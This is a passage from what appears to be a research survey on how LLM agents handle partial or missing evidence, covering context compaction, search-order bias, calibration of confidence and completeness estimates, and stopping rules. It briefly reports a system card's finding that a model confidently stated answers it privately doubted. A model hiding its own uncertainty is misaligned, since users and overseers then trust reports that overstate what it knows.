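The summarising model has the same weakness. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that a model asked to compress 96,000 tokens produces short and inconsistent summaries. Summarising earlier, in smaller pieces, should lose fewer details, but it means choosing what to keep with less information about what the agent will need.

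### When a summary loses less than a cut

Min and Chen compared several ways of shortening the history on 168 AppWorld tasks, using GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent.

| What the harness kept | Tasks solved | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 84.1% | 12.1 |
| Summary and the latest step | 76.8% | 18.6 |
| Selected tool calls and outputs, unaltered | 74.8% | 22.4 |
| Only the most recent history | 53.2% | 30.0 |

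On easy tasks, which took about ten steps, the agent solved 95.9% with either a summary or only the recent history. On the hardest tasks, it solved only 18.5% with the recent history, compared with 69.8% with the full history. Longer tasks produce more early results. Keeping only the recent history drops them all, while a summary can keep something from each. Part of the summary's advantage may come from having more text, since its longest prompts averaged about 9,600 tokens, compared with about 7,100 for the recent history alone.

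When the agent can easily fetch the evidence again, summarizing an old output has little advantage over deleting it. *TurnCost* cites a test on coding tasks in which a trained model shortened old outputs, and the agent solved 60% of the tasks at 65.2% of the original cost. With the outputs deleted instead, the agent solved 58% at 65.5% of the original cost.

When exact details matter, truncated output is better than a summary, provided it includes those details. Zahn and Chana (2026) observe in *Facts as First Class Objects* that summaries discard specific numbers, exceptions and fine distinctions first. The agent could learn from a summary of all 250 contracts that 30 renew automatically, which it couldn't learn from the first 100 records alone. But it would still have to open the records to report each contract's notice period.

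## How unseen evidence biases conclusions

An agent that has seen only part of the evidence can still reach a sound conclusion if it accounts for the part it hasn't seen. Suppose the manager asks whether the company has a contract with a particular supplier. The file has 250 rows in random order, and before looking, the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the contract exists. It reads 100 rows and doesn't find it.

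Of 1,000 such files, 500 would contain the contract, and in 200 of those the agent would find it in the first 100 rows. The agent would find nothing in the other 800 files, but 300 of them would contain the contract. When the agent finds nothing, the probability that the contract exists is therefore 300/800, or 37.5%.

In general, let p be the probability before the search, and let d be the chance that the search would have found the record if it exists. After a search that finds nothing, the probability is

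p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Here p is 0.5 and d is 100/250, or 0.4. The probability falls to 17% after 200 rows and 4% after 240, and it reaches zero only when the agent has read the whole file.

Under the formula, a failed search is some evidence that the record doesn't exist, unless d is zero and the search had no chance of finding it. The higher d is, the stronger the evidence. The common saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore true only when d is zero. An agent that finds no contract in the 100 rows should lower its estimate that one exists below 50%, but not to zero.

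### Row order and missing totals

The share of the file the agent has read equals d only if the rows are in random order. The table shows other cases, and in all of them the agent has read 100 of 250 rows. The 95% and 5% are assumptions for illustration.

| Order of the rows | Chance that the first 100 include the contract, if it exists | Probability that it exists, if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40% | 37.5% |
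| Best match to the supplier's name first | 95% | 5% |
| Oldest first, when the contract is probably recent | 5% | 49% |
| Alphabetical, when row 100 is past the supplier's name | 100% | 0% |

An agent needs to know how a tool sorts its results, because the first 100 rows can almost settle a question or provide almost no evidence about it, depending on the order.

An agent also needs to know how many rows a file has. Suppose an agent is looking for a contract that it thinks is 50% likely to exist. The tool returns 100 rows in random order without a total, and the contract isn't among them. If the agent thinks these rows are equally likely to be the whole file or the first 100 of 250, the probability that the contract exists is now 23%. An agent that assumes the output is complete would put it at zero.

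Similarly, the agent that found 12 renewal clauses in 100 randomly ordered contracts should expect about 30 in all 250. If it had no idea beforehand how common the clause was, the chance that the other 150 contracts contain none is less than one in 100,000. But scaling up is valid only for a random sample. If the tool had listed the most relevant contracts first, the first 100 might have contained 28 of the 30 clauses, and scaling up would have given an estimate of 70.

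### How people treat evidence they can't see

People often ignore missing evidence even when they know about it. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) had a computer draw six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and paid participants for estimating the average accurately. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as the guess, adding others if there were fewer than three, and hid the rest. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before starting.

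In one task, participants who guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100 and each had an expected value of 70, so the best estimate of the average was (520 + 140)/6 = 110. Someone who ignored the hidden numbers would estimate 130. The 74 people in this condition gave a median estimate of 120. A control group of 38 people, who saw a 70 in place of each hidden number, gave a median estimate of 110.

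Few participants partially corrected for the hidden numbers. Across three versions of the experiment, 53% followed a fairly consistent rule, and 87% of those either corrected fully or ignored the hidden numbers completely. Lack of skill doesn't explain this well, since almost 80% could work out the average of numbers above or below 100 when asked directly. Participants also tended to ignore hidden numbers that the computer had selected at random.

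Enke concludes that participants often didn't think of the hidden numbers. A one-line hint to pay attention to them reduced average neglect from 0.50 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 means full correction and 1 means none. Harder arithmetic increased neglect, while feedback on earlier answers didn't reduce it. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) also found strong evidence of this neglect in an investment game where people learned from others' results.

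*The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024) studied people who didn't know they were missing information. The researchers asked 1,261 Americans whether a school with a failing water supply should merge with another school. A control group read three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral point. Everyone else read the neutral point and only one side's arguments.

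Participants who read only one side's arguments considered their information just as adequate as the control group did, but their recommendations depended heavily on which side they had read. About 88% of those who read only the arguments for merging recommended it, compared with 55% of the control group and about 23% of those who read only the arguments against.

People with half the information were also more confident, averaging 71 out of 100 compared with 65 in the control group. This may be because one-sided evidence contains no conflict. If so, removing the only document that contradicts the others could make an agent both wrong and more confident.

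The researchers had predicted that people would stick to their first recommendation after reading the other side. Most did, but enough changed their minds that 52% of these participants now favoured merging, close to the control group's 55%. The case was fictional and few participants can have had strong views on it, so people may be harder to persuade on familiar issues. Gehlbach and colleagues also acknowledge that participants had no way of knowing that arguments were missing. An agent likewise has no way of knowing that evidence is missing when a harness cuts its results without notice.

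### Whether language models notice missing text

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), an early test of whether models can identify missing text, removed about 10% of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes. It showed 14 models both the complete and shortened versions and asked them to list the missing lines, which a simple program could do perfectly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 score of 71.2 out of 100, and no model scored above 40 on code changes.

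Models were much better at finding inserted lines than deleted ones. The three models the researchers tested on insertions scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86 on code. Fu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on relevant parts of its input, because a deleted line leaves nothing to draw on. Putting a "missing line" marker at each gap raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average from 66.9 to 83.3 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1.

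These scores are out of date, and newer ones are scarce. In June 2026, the AbsenceBench website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still listed only the original 14 models. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which proposes a standard format for describing machine-learning tests, reports a re-run with scores of 98.6 on poems and 100 on numbers, but only 23 and 45 on code changes in two versions of the test that AI agents had rebuilt from the original paper. The large gap between these versions suggests that the rebuilt tests, as well as the model, affected the result.

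Omissions are also hard to detect when the missing content is a fact rather than an exact line. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges the transcript of a medical consultation and a note summarising it. They measured how often a judge scored a flawed note below an otherwise identical correct one, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 79–94% when the note contained added or altered facts, but 50–63% when a fact was missing.

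Rewording the question didn't make the judges reliable. They did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. The best version caught 37% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of correct notes. Fox and colleagues argue that "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing specific to check. A contract agent could do the same if it had a separate list of suppliers, such as one from the accounts department, to compare with its results.

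A search agent rarely has the complete text to compare its evidence against, so it has to judge whether that evidence covers the question. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tests this by giving models evidence that doesn't contain the item in question. If the evidence covers everything the question asks about, the model should conclude that the item is absent. If the evidence is partial, or complete only for a narrower question, the correct answer is "unknown". Models wrongly concluded that the item was absent more often when the evidence was partial than when it was complete for a narrower question. The size of the error varied with the model, the prompt and the source of the documents.

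A model may also fill a gap in the evidence from memory. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) gave models questions that the supplied material only partly covered. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts. Adding one sentence telling it to stay within the material reduced this rate to zero, so the model was evidently able to avoid such claims.

Missing text can also change what the visible text means. Contracts often give ordinary words special definitions, and *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tests GPT-6 Astra and two other models on passages without those definitions. An answer can fit the visible passages and still be wrong under the contract as a whole. The models sometimes give the same wrong answer when asked again, so consistent answers do not prove that an agent has seen the definition it needs.

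For some strong models, missing evidence now causes far more errors than misreading does. *VELD-QA* (2026) tests models on questions about long documents with charts and other images. It gives them either exactly the pages they need or the top three pages from a search. When the search found every necessary page, GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models scored only 1.9 to 4.2 points lower than with the exact pages. When it missed one, they scored 35 to 39 points lower. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro lost 26 and 20 points even when the search found every necessary page, mostly because they cited the right page but took the wrong value from it.

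### The same search results in two orders

When an agent chooses what to read, the order of its search results can determine which evidence it never sees. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, by Yanru Xiao and Yingwei Yu, tested this with ten models and 1,000 fictional worlds. Because the worlds were fictional, the models couldn't know the answers from training. Each world consisted of 19 to 29 documents of about 18 words. The main test of result order used 200 worlds for each model.

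One question was who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents gave the correct answer, Ines Ashdown, and two gave Maren Morrow. The agent's first search returned one document supporting each name and one unrelated document. The researchers ran every question twice, changing only which of the two relevant documents came first. The agent could make three tool calls, enough to search once and read two documents.

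They also ran a version without search, giving the model all five relevant documents in full, with either a misleading or a correct one first. The second and third columns of the table show how many percentage points more often each model gave the wrong answer when the misleading document came first. The last two columns cover only the search runs with the misleading document first, split by whether the agent opened a document supporting the correct answer.

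| Model | Increase when searching | Increase with all evidence supplied | Wrong after opening correct evidence | Wrong without opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 66% of 181 | 100% of 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 69% of 193 | 29% of 7 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 22% of 159 | 100% of 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | −1.0 | 41% of 198 | 100% of 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 0% of 58 | 43% of 142 |
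| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 12% of 175 | 100% of 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 16% of 190 | 100% of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 34% of 165 | 51% of 35 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 4% of 192 | 100% of 8 |

All nine increases in the search runs were statistically significant. When the models were given all the evidence, only Qwen3-Next showed a significant effect. The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, showed an increase of 9.6 points when searching, but it returned so many empty responses that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. It showed no effect when given all the evidence.

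Claude Opus 5 and MiniMax M2.5 went wrong at different stages. Opus 5 never gave the wrong answer after opening a correct document, but it opened one in only 58 of 200 runs. Search snippets often showed the start of the other name, so Opus 5 may have overlooked signs that the sources disagreed. MiniMax opened a correct document in 181 runs and still gave the wrong answer in two-thirds of them. Prompting Opus 5 to open another document might fix most of its errors, but MiniMax would need to change how it weighs what it reads.

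Some models often declined to choose a name, which limited the order's effect on them. GLM-5 declined in 89% of its search runs and Opus 5 in 3%. Declining was often reasonable, because an agent that opened both relevant documents on the first page had one source for each name. It would have had to search further to learn that three documents supported Ashdown and two supported Morrow.

This also complicates the comparison with the version without search, where the model could see that majority immediately. In that version, models also received full documents instead of snippets and didn't have to use up tool calls. The remaining documents were in a different random order in each run, and the runs came from an earlier stage of the study. Xiao and Yu therefore attribute the difference to the whole search setting, not to any one feature. Models that gave few wrong answers without search didn't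 always give many correct ones. With the misleading document first, GLM-5 answered correctly in only 60 of 200 runs and declined to answer in the other 140.

The size of the effect also depended on the search setup, with Opus 5's increase at 7 points in one earlier version of the test and 36 in another. The scoring was imperfect, since a response counted as adopting the wrong answer if an AI judge graded it incorrect and it contained the wrong name. Removing the scoring mistakes the researchers found in a partial check reduced Opus 5's increase from 26 to 23 points.

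### Dead ends and wrong hypotheses

An agent can also miss evidence because its earlier searches keep it on the wrong trail. In a second test, Xiao and Yu added ten searches along a dead end to the agent's history and asked it to continue. For comparison, they gave other runs an equally long history of unrelated searches. They counted the agent as having switched to the trail that led to the answer if at least one later search returned mostly documents from that trail.

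Without any history, all nine models tested switched every time. Qwen3-Next switched in 87% of runs after the unrelated history, but in only 23.5% after the dead end. The effect was much smaller for seven other models, which switched 4 to 17 percentage points less often after the dead end than after the unrelated history. MiniMax always switched. Describing the earlier searches as someone else's work made no detectable difference, so the effect did not appear to come from the models having done the searches themselves.

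In a third test, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. In each world, three firsthand records from the time supported the correct answer and three later records supported the wrong one. The suggestion did not detectably reduce the accuracy of Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Sonnet 4.6. The table shows the six models that became less accurate. Figures before the arrow are without the suggestion, and figures after it are with the suggestion.

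| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Correct evidence in search results | Correct evidence opened | Wrong answer after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76% → 21% | 76% → 21% | 19% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 76% → 35% | 76% → 33% | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 76% → 66% | 58% → 26% | 2% → 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 76% → 75% | 75% → 68% | 23% → 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 76% → 75% | 76% → 74% | 1% → 25% |
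| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75% → 75% | 75% → 74% | 5% → 18% |

The two GPT models missed the correct evidence at the search stage. Luna included the name the user suggested in 79% of its queries, compared with 14% when the user made no suggestion. The search tool matched keywords, so these queries mostly returned documents containing that name. The test therefore can't show whether Luna favoured the user's answer or just copied a name into its queries. Qwen3-Next usually had the correct evidence in its results but opened it much less often, like the agents that left a simulator's report unopened and answered from their own files. The other three models nearly always opened the correct evidence when it appeared in their results, but were more likely to reject it.

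Xiao and Yu then told agents to search for evidence against their leading answer before replying. Accuracy rose by 30 points for Luna, 40 for Sol and 23 for Qwen3-Next, and all three also opened more of the correct evidence. GLM-5 gained 30 points while opening hardly any more of it, so the instruction probably changed how it weighed the documents. MiniMax opened correct evidence 7 points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. They tried these instructions on only six models and treat the results as exploratory.

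## How confident agents are and whether they can tell what is missing

Partial evidence does less harm if the agent knows how far to trust it. Under Weitzman's rule, an agent that overvalues its current answer stops too early even if it gets everything else right.

### Three estimates and how to score them

An agent can estimate how likely its answer is to be right, how likely it is to succeed at the task, and how much of the relevant evidence it has found (its completeness estimate). In the contract example, the agent could be almost certain of each contract it listed, but its list was only 40% complete, so it had not done what the manager asked. Even a nearly complete search can fail. An agent with a 95% chance of finding each of 30 contracts, independently of the others, finds all 30 only 21% of the time.

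Researchers usually get estimates of confidence and completeness by asking the model for them. In tests of browsing agents, they tell the agent to add a confidence figure from 0 to 100 to its answer. They can ask about task success before, during or after the work, and can ask a separate agent built on the same model. For an estimate of completeness, they show the model what it has collected and ask what fraction of the total this is. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) scores the agent's written reasoning rather than figures from the agent, checking whether the agent recognises what it has found and identifies what is missing. An agent can do well on both and still give a wrong answer.

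Expected calibration error measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, but not whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures that separation as the probability that the agent gave higher confidence to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. An agent that states the same confidence every time has an AUROC of 0.5, even if it is perfectly calibrated. Completeness estimates are harder to score because someone has to know everything there was to find.

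### Confidence in answers found by browsing

The strongest models now correctly answer more than 90% of the questions in BrowseComp, the usual test of browsing agents, so harder tests give a better picture of current calibration. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the 544 questions in *LoHoSearch* from the links between Wikipedia articles, choosing clues that fit many possible answers. *K-BrowseComp* includes 300 handwritten questions about Korean topics. Three models were evaluated on both harder tests.

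| Model | LoHoSearch: correct | LoHoSearch: calibration error | K-BrowseComp: correct | K-BrowseComp: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 35% | 48 points | 46% | 32 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 16% | 35 points | 30% | 18 points |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 58 points | 31% | 27 points |

All three were less accurate and worse calibrated on LoHoSearch than on K-BrowseComp. Difficulty may not be the only reason, since K-BrowseComp allowed only ten searches per question, while one DeepSeek model averaged 61 tool calls in its correct runs on LoHoSearch.

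Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 13% of the LoHoSearch questions correctly and had a calibration error of 72 points, so it must have been very confident in many of its wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues interpret the high calibration errors as a sign that the models were uncertain, but an agent that recognised its uncertainty would state low confidence and have a small error. The calibration figures are somewhat noisy because some models left out their confidence.

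Badly calibrated confidence can still help choose between answers. When the researchers ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash 16 times on each question and kept the answer with the highest stated confidence, 24.6% of those answers were correct, compared with 9.3% for a single run. The model's calibration error was 48 points, but its confidence tended to be higher when it was right.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested whether confidence falls when evidence is harder to find. Six models answered 41 questions about invented financial documents, with three runs per question. The folder held either only the documents they needed or those documents plus many irrelevant ones. Every model was less accurate when the irrelevant documents were included, by 4 to 18 percentage points.

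GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence hardly changed between the small folder and the full one. With the small folder, it gave at least 90% confidence for all 123 answers, averaging 98.5%, and 83% were correct. With the full folder, it gave at least 90% for 118 answers, averaging 98.4%, and 81% of those were correct. Claude Fable 5's confidence was closer to its accuracy. For the full-folder answers where it gave at least 90%, its confidence averaged 93.5% and 89% were correct.

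The scoring program probably made the models look more overconfident than they were, because it rejected some correct answers over their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". With the full folder, the models gave a confidence of at least 80% for 72% of all their wrong answers, but a provisional rescoring reduced this share to about half.

An agent may also have doubts that it doesn't express. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Better self-knowledge wouldn't fix this, because the model already had the doubt and left it out. The finding is about individual answers, so it doesn't show how often the model overstates how complete a search was.

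### Whether agents can predict their own success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied agents' predictions of success on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. One agent attempted each task, and separate agents built on the same model estimated its chance of success. Agents estimating before the attempt could read the task and the existing code but couldn't run anything. Those estimating afterward could also see the finished change, and in one version the researchers told them to look for bugs first.

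| Model and share of tasks solved | Time of estimate | Average estimate | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex, 35% | before | 70% | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| | after | 73% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| | after, looking for bugs | 61% | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | before | 99% | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | after | 77% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| | after, looking for bugs | 62% | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | before | 64% | 0.38 | 0.64 |
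| | after | 61% | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| | after, looking for bugs | 47% | 0.24 | 0.64 |

All three models were overconfident at each of these points. Gemini was the most overconfident at review, predicting 77% success on average when the true rate was 22%. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or higher, but only 11% of the estimates for solved tasks put it below 30%.

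Estimates made before the attempt distinguished successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews did, although the reviewing agents had more information. This held for all three models, but none of the individual differences was statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues omit this caveat from the abstract on the ICLR website.

Telling agents to look for bugs gave the best calibration for every model. For GPT, the instruction just lowered all the estimates by about the same amount, 11 points on solved tasks and 12 on failed ones. Rescaling the ordinary estimates worked much better, reducing the calibration error to 0.01. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on solved tasks and 16 on failed ones, and Gemini's by 5 and 18, which suggests these models did find real problems. These differences weren't statistically significant either.

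One task involved a data field missing from the output of OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. The change added the field to the data that the program fetches, and the ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that the code preparing the output would still leave the field out and gave the change a 25% chance, and it did fail. Reviews that looked for bugs cost $0.52 per task on average, compared with $0.23 for ordinary reviews.

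The researchers also asked for estimates when the attempt was 25%, 50% and 75% complete. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 17%, and its calibration error fell from 0.31 to 0.21. But its AUROC also fell, from 0.62 to 0.52, because its confidence dropped by 46 points in successful attempts and by only 38 in failed ones. An agent that gave up after such a drop would have abandoned good attempts at least as often as bad ones.

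Other tests show varying degrees of overconfidence. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five benchmarks tested, with calibration errors between 0.24 and 0.66. In *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), GPT-5.5 judged whether it could complete 46 command-line tasks, and its calibration error was 0.19. The error was 0.14 with a different harness, but the difference could be due to chance. Since the two papers used different tasks, these figures don't show whether newer models are better calibrated.

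### Why more information can make an estimate worse

Extra information shouldn't make a careful agent's estimates worse on average, because the agent could ignore it. If reviews really are less accurate than earlier estimates, the agent must be misjudging what the new information shows. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change distracts the agent from the difficulty of the task. In one case, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success before the attempt because the solution depended on the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing the change, it estimated 82%, but the change failed.

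This mistake can be large. Suppose 98% of correct changes look plausible, but so do 95% of faulty ones. The likelihood ratio is then 0.98/0.95, or 1.03, so looking plausible should raise a change's chance of success from 35% to only 36%. An agent that used a ratio of 4 would raise it to 68%. A search agent can make the same error, because a query containing a suspected answer will often return pages that mention that answer whether or not it is correct.

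The type of tool may also matter. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on factual questions with a search tool and on mathematics problems with a tool for running code. The study compared three settings: answering without tools, using the tool when prompted, and using it after training. The table shows the model's average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three settings.

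| Test | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 | code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| MATH-500 | code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues blame the noise in search results. Another possible reason is that faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a misguided search usually returns something relevant to the query. The mathematics results are harder to interpret because prompting the model to use code also reduced its accuracy, from 63% to 49% on MATH-500. The model is also much smaller than those in leading agents. Xuan and colleagues later reduced the overconfidence by rewarding calibration during training.

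Current models can also misjudge new information. In *NIBench* (2026), agents judged claims about brain imaging as supported, contradicted or undetermined, with and without data to analyse. Across three research questions, the data raised Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy from 59% to 73% and GPT-6 Astra's from 41% to 73%. But on the question about the protein tau, Opus 5.5 fell from 75% to 67% while Astra rose from 33% to 86%. Opus 5.5 made 18 judgments that were too certain and 11 that were too cautious, so lowering its confidence across the board would fix some errors and worsen others.

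Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, points out that errors can also build on each other during a run, because a confident mistake can produce a misleading tool result that makes the agent more confident in its next step. Mao proposes lowering an agent's confidence when a tool result differs from what the agent expected, such as when a call it expected to succeed returns an error. That wouldn't catch output that a tool had truncated without notice, because the call would still appear to have succeeded.

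### Estimating how much is still missing

*SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests agents' estimates of how complete their evidence is by treating a single document as all the evidence on its topic. The documents are 120 Wikipedia articles, averaging 46 passages each, and 80 surveys of machine-learning research, averaging 103. The agent receives the document's abstract and can make up to 100 queries, ten at a time. The search tool returns every passage whose similarity to a query exceeds 0.65, where 1 is the maximum.

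The best agents found 42.5% of the passages in the Wikipedia articles and 29.2% of those in the surveys. These percentages depend partly on the similarity threshold. For example, a threshold of 0.70 would have excluded a passage that gave a Maserati's acceleration, because its similarity to a query about the car's acceleration and weight was 0.697. The six models are also small or old by current standards.

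Models found a much smaller share of the passages in biomedical articles (10% to 19%) than in articles about cars (40% to 68%). In the Wikipedia results, differences between articles accounted for 71% of the variation, and the choice of model for about 2%. One model scored zero on three articles about Chinese politicians because its provider's content filter blocked every request.

The researchers also varied how the harness presented the agent's earlier work. A raw history contained every query and its results, including repeated passages. A deduplicated history contained each passage once and left out the queries. A third version, meant as an upper limit, showed the structure of the whole document with a marker for each missing passage. The table shows the share of passages that four of the models found.

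| Model | Wikipedia: raw | Wikipedia: deduplicated | Wikipedia: gaps marked | Surveys: raw | Surveys: deduplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 30.2% | 42.5% | 50.8% | 13.9% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 27.5% | 41.0% | 57.6% | 11.6% | 23.1% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 24.2% | 38.5% | 52.8% | 13.4% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.1% | 37.9% | 42.2% | 19.1% | 29.2% |

Agents with the raw history soon began repeating similar queries. Kim and colleagues think the longer history overloaded the models' attention. Seeing their own earlier queries may also have led the models to write similar ones. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the deduplicated history removed both the repeated passages and the queries.

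For the completeness estimates, the researchers gave every model the same random selections of passages, from very few to all of them. The prompt included the abstract and the number of passages collected, but not the total. They scored the estimates with R², which is 1 for perfect estimates, 0 for estimates as accurate as always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

Four of the six models had negative scores on both sets of documents. GPT-oss-120b did best, with 0.43 on Wikipedia and 0.45 on the surveys. Gemini 2.0 Flash did worst, at −1.55 and −1.41, and often estimated that a collection was nearly complete when it contained very little. An agent relying on such estimates would stop far too early. GPT-4o-mini underestimated how complete nearly complete collections were, which would lead an agent to search too long.

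All six models overestimated completeness when they had almost none of the passages. This alone doesn't prove they were biased, because an estimate can't go below zero. A sensible agent that couldn't tell whether it had 5% or 50% of the passages would choose a figure in between, and would overestimate whenever the truth was 5%. The negative R² scores are stronger evidence of poor judgment.

*Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) notes that tools returning only the closest matches rarely report what share of the relevant material they found. When a tool leaves this out, the model can only guess how complete the results are, so a stronger model can't fully solve the problem.

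### How much a corrected estimate can guarantee

Kim and colleagues correct the estimates using conformal prediction, a method that turns past errors into a margin around a new estimate. For Wikipedia, they measured a model's absolute error on 297 selections of passages and sorted these errors from smallest to largest. To cover the truth 90% of the time, they took the error at position

⌈(297 + 1) × 0.9⌉ = 269,

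where the brackets mean rounding up. That error is the half-width, q. If a new estimate is ĉ, the true completeness should lie between ĉ − q and ĉ + q at least 90% of the time, provided that the new selection comes from the same kind of random process.

For GPT-oss-120b, q is 0.378. If the model estimates that a collection is 95% complete, the lower limit is 0.95 − 0.378 = 0.572, so the method can guarantee only about 57% completeness. Even an estimate of 100% gives a guarantee of only about 62%. The other models do worse.

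| Model | R² on Wikipedia | Half-width | Guaranteed completeness if the model says 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 0.43 | 0.378 | 62% |
| GPT-oss-20b | 0.08 | 0.462 | 54% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.13 | 0.514 | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.53 | 0.560 | 44% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | −0.38 | 0.573 | 43% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.55 | 0.742 | 26% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that larger reasoning models need the least correction. Their results only partly support this, because Qwen3-235B, a reasoning model about twice the size of GPT-oss-120b, needs a wider margin than GPT-4o-mini.

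They propose that an agent should stop once the lower limit, ĉ − q, reaches a target set by the user. With these margins, the lower limit would never reach a target of 80%, so the agent would always use its whole search budget. Underestimates don't cause premature stops, so the margin could be based only on overestimates, which would make the lower limit at least as high. The size of any increase would depend on how many of the largest errors were underestimates.

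### When the agent chooses the moment to stop

The 90% guarantee doesn't automatically hold when an agent stops. It applies to cases chosen without regard to the estimate, but under the stopping rule the agent stops when the estimate is high, including when it is much too high.

Suppose an agent is stuck at 50% completeness and the user's target is 55%. With a half-width of 0.378, the agent stops only if its estimate reaches 0.928. That estimate is off by at least 0.428, more than the half-width, so the guarantee fails every time the agent stops. If each estimate independently has a 5% chance of being that high and the agent checks ten times, it will stop wrongly in about 40% of runs, even though the interval could still contain the truth in 95% of all checks. Estimates within a run are probably similar, which would change the 40%.

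Calibrating on whole runs would solve this problem in principle. For each practice run with a known total, a researcher would let the agent use its full budget and record its largest overestimate at any step, then use these figures to set the margin. If new runs resemble the practice runs, the lower limit holds at every step in at least 90% of them, including the step where the agent stops. However, the largest overestimate in ten checks is usually bigger than a typical one, so this method may require a larger margin and make the guaranteed lower limit even less useful.

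Kim and colleagues did not test their stopping rule in live searches. They warn that real agents don't collect passages at random, and that errors may build up over a run.

### Detecting early commitment inside the model

An agent may settle on an approach long before anyone asks how confident it is. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of this in a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. They ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 HotpotQA questions and compared the hidden states across runs at the fourth step. When the states were more similar, the runs tended to vary less in length (a correlation of −0.35). They found the same pattern in two other models and on a second set of questions.

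Much of this pattern arises because runs that retrieve the same text have similar hidden states and proceed in similar ways. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted variation in length better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63. Once Mehta and Datta accounted for that text, the hidden states no longer added significant information. The pattern was also absent on the harder half of the questions.

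Similar hidden states don't show that an agent has stopped too early. The average similarity between hidden states was 0.93 for questions the model consistently got wrong and 0.90 for those it usually got right, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Agreement between final answers can also mislead, since the model got 23 of the 100 questions wrong in all ten runs.

A monitor using three unfinished runs could distinguish the most stable questions from the most variable ones with an AUROC of 0.81. Mehta and Datta suggest using this signal to decide which questions need more runs, more evidence or human review. They advise against ending a search just because the runs agree, unless a separate check confirms the answer. The method needs access to the model's internal states, which providers of closed models don't normally offer.

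## What makes agents stop searching

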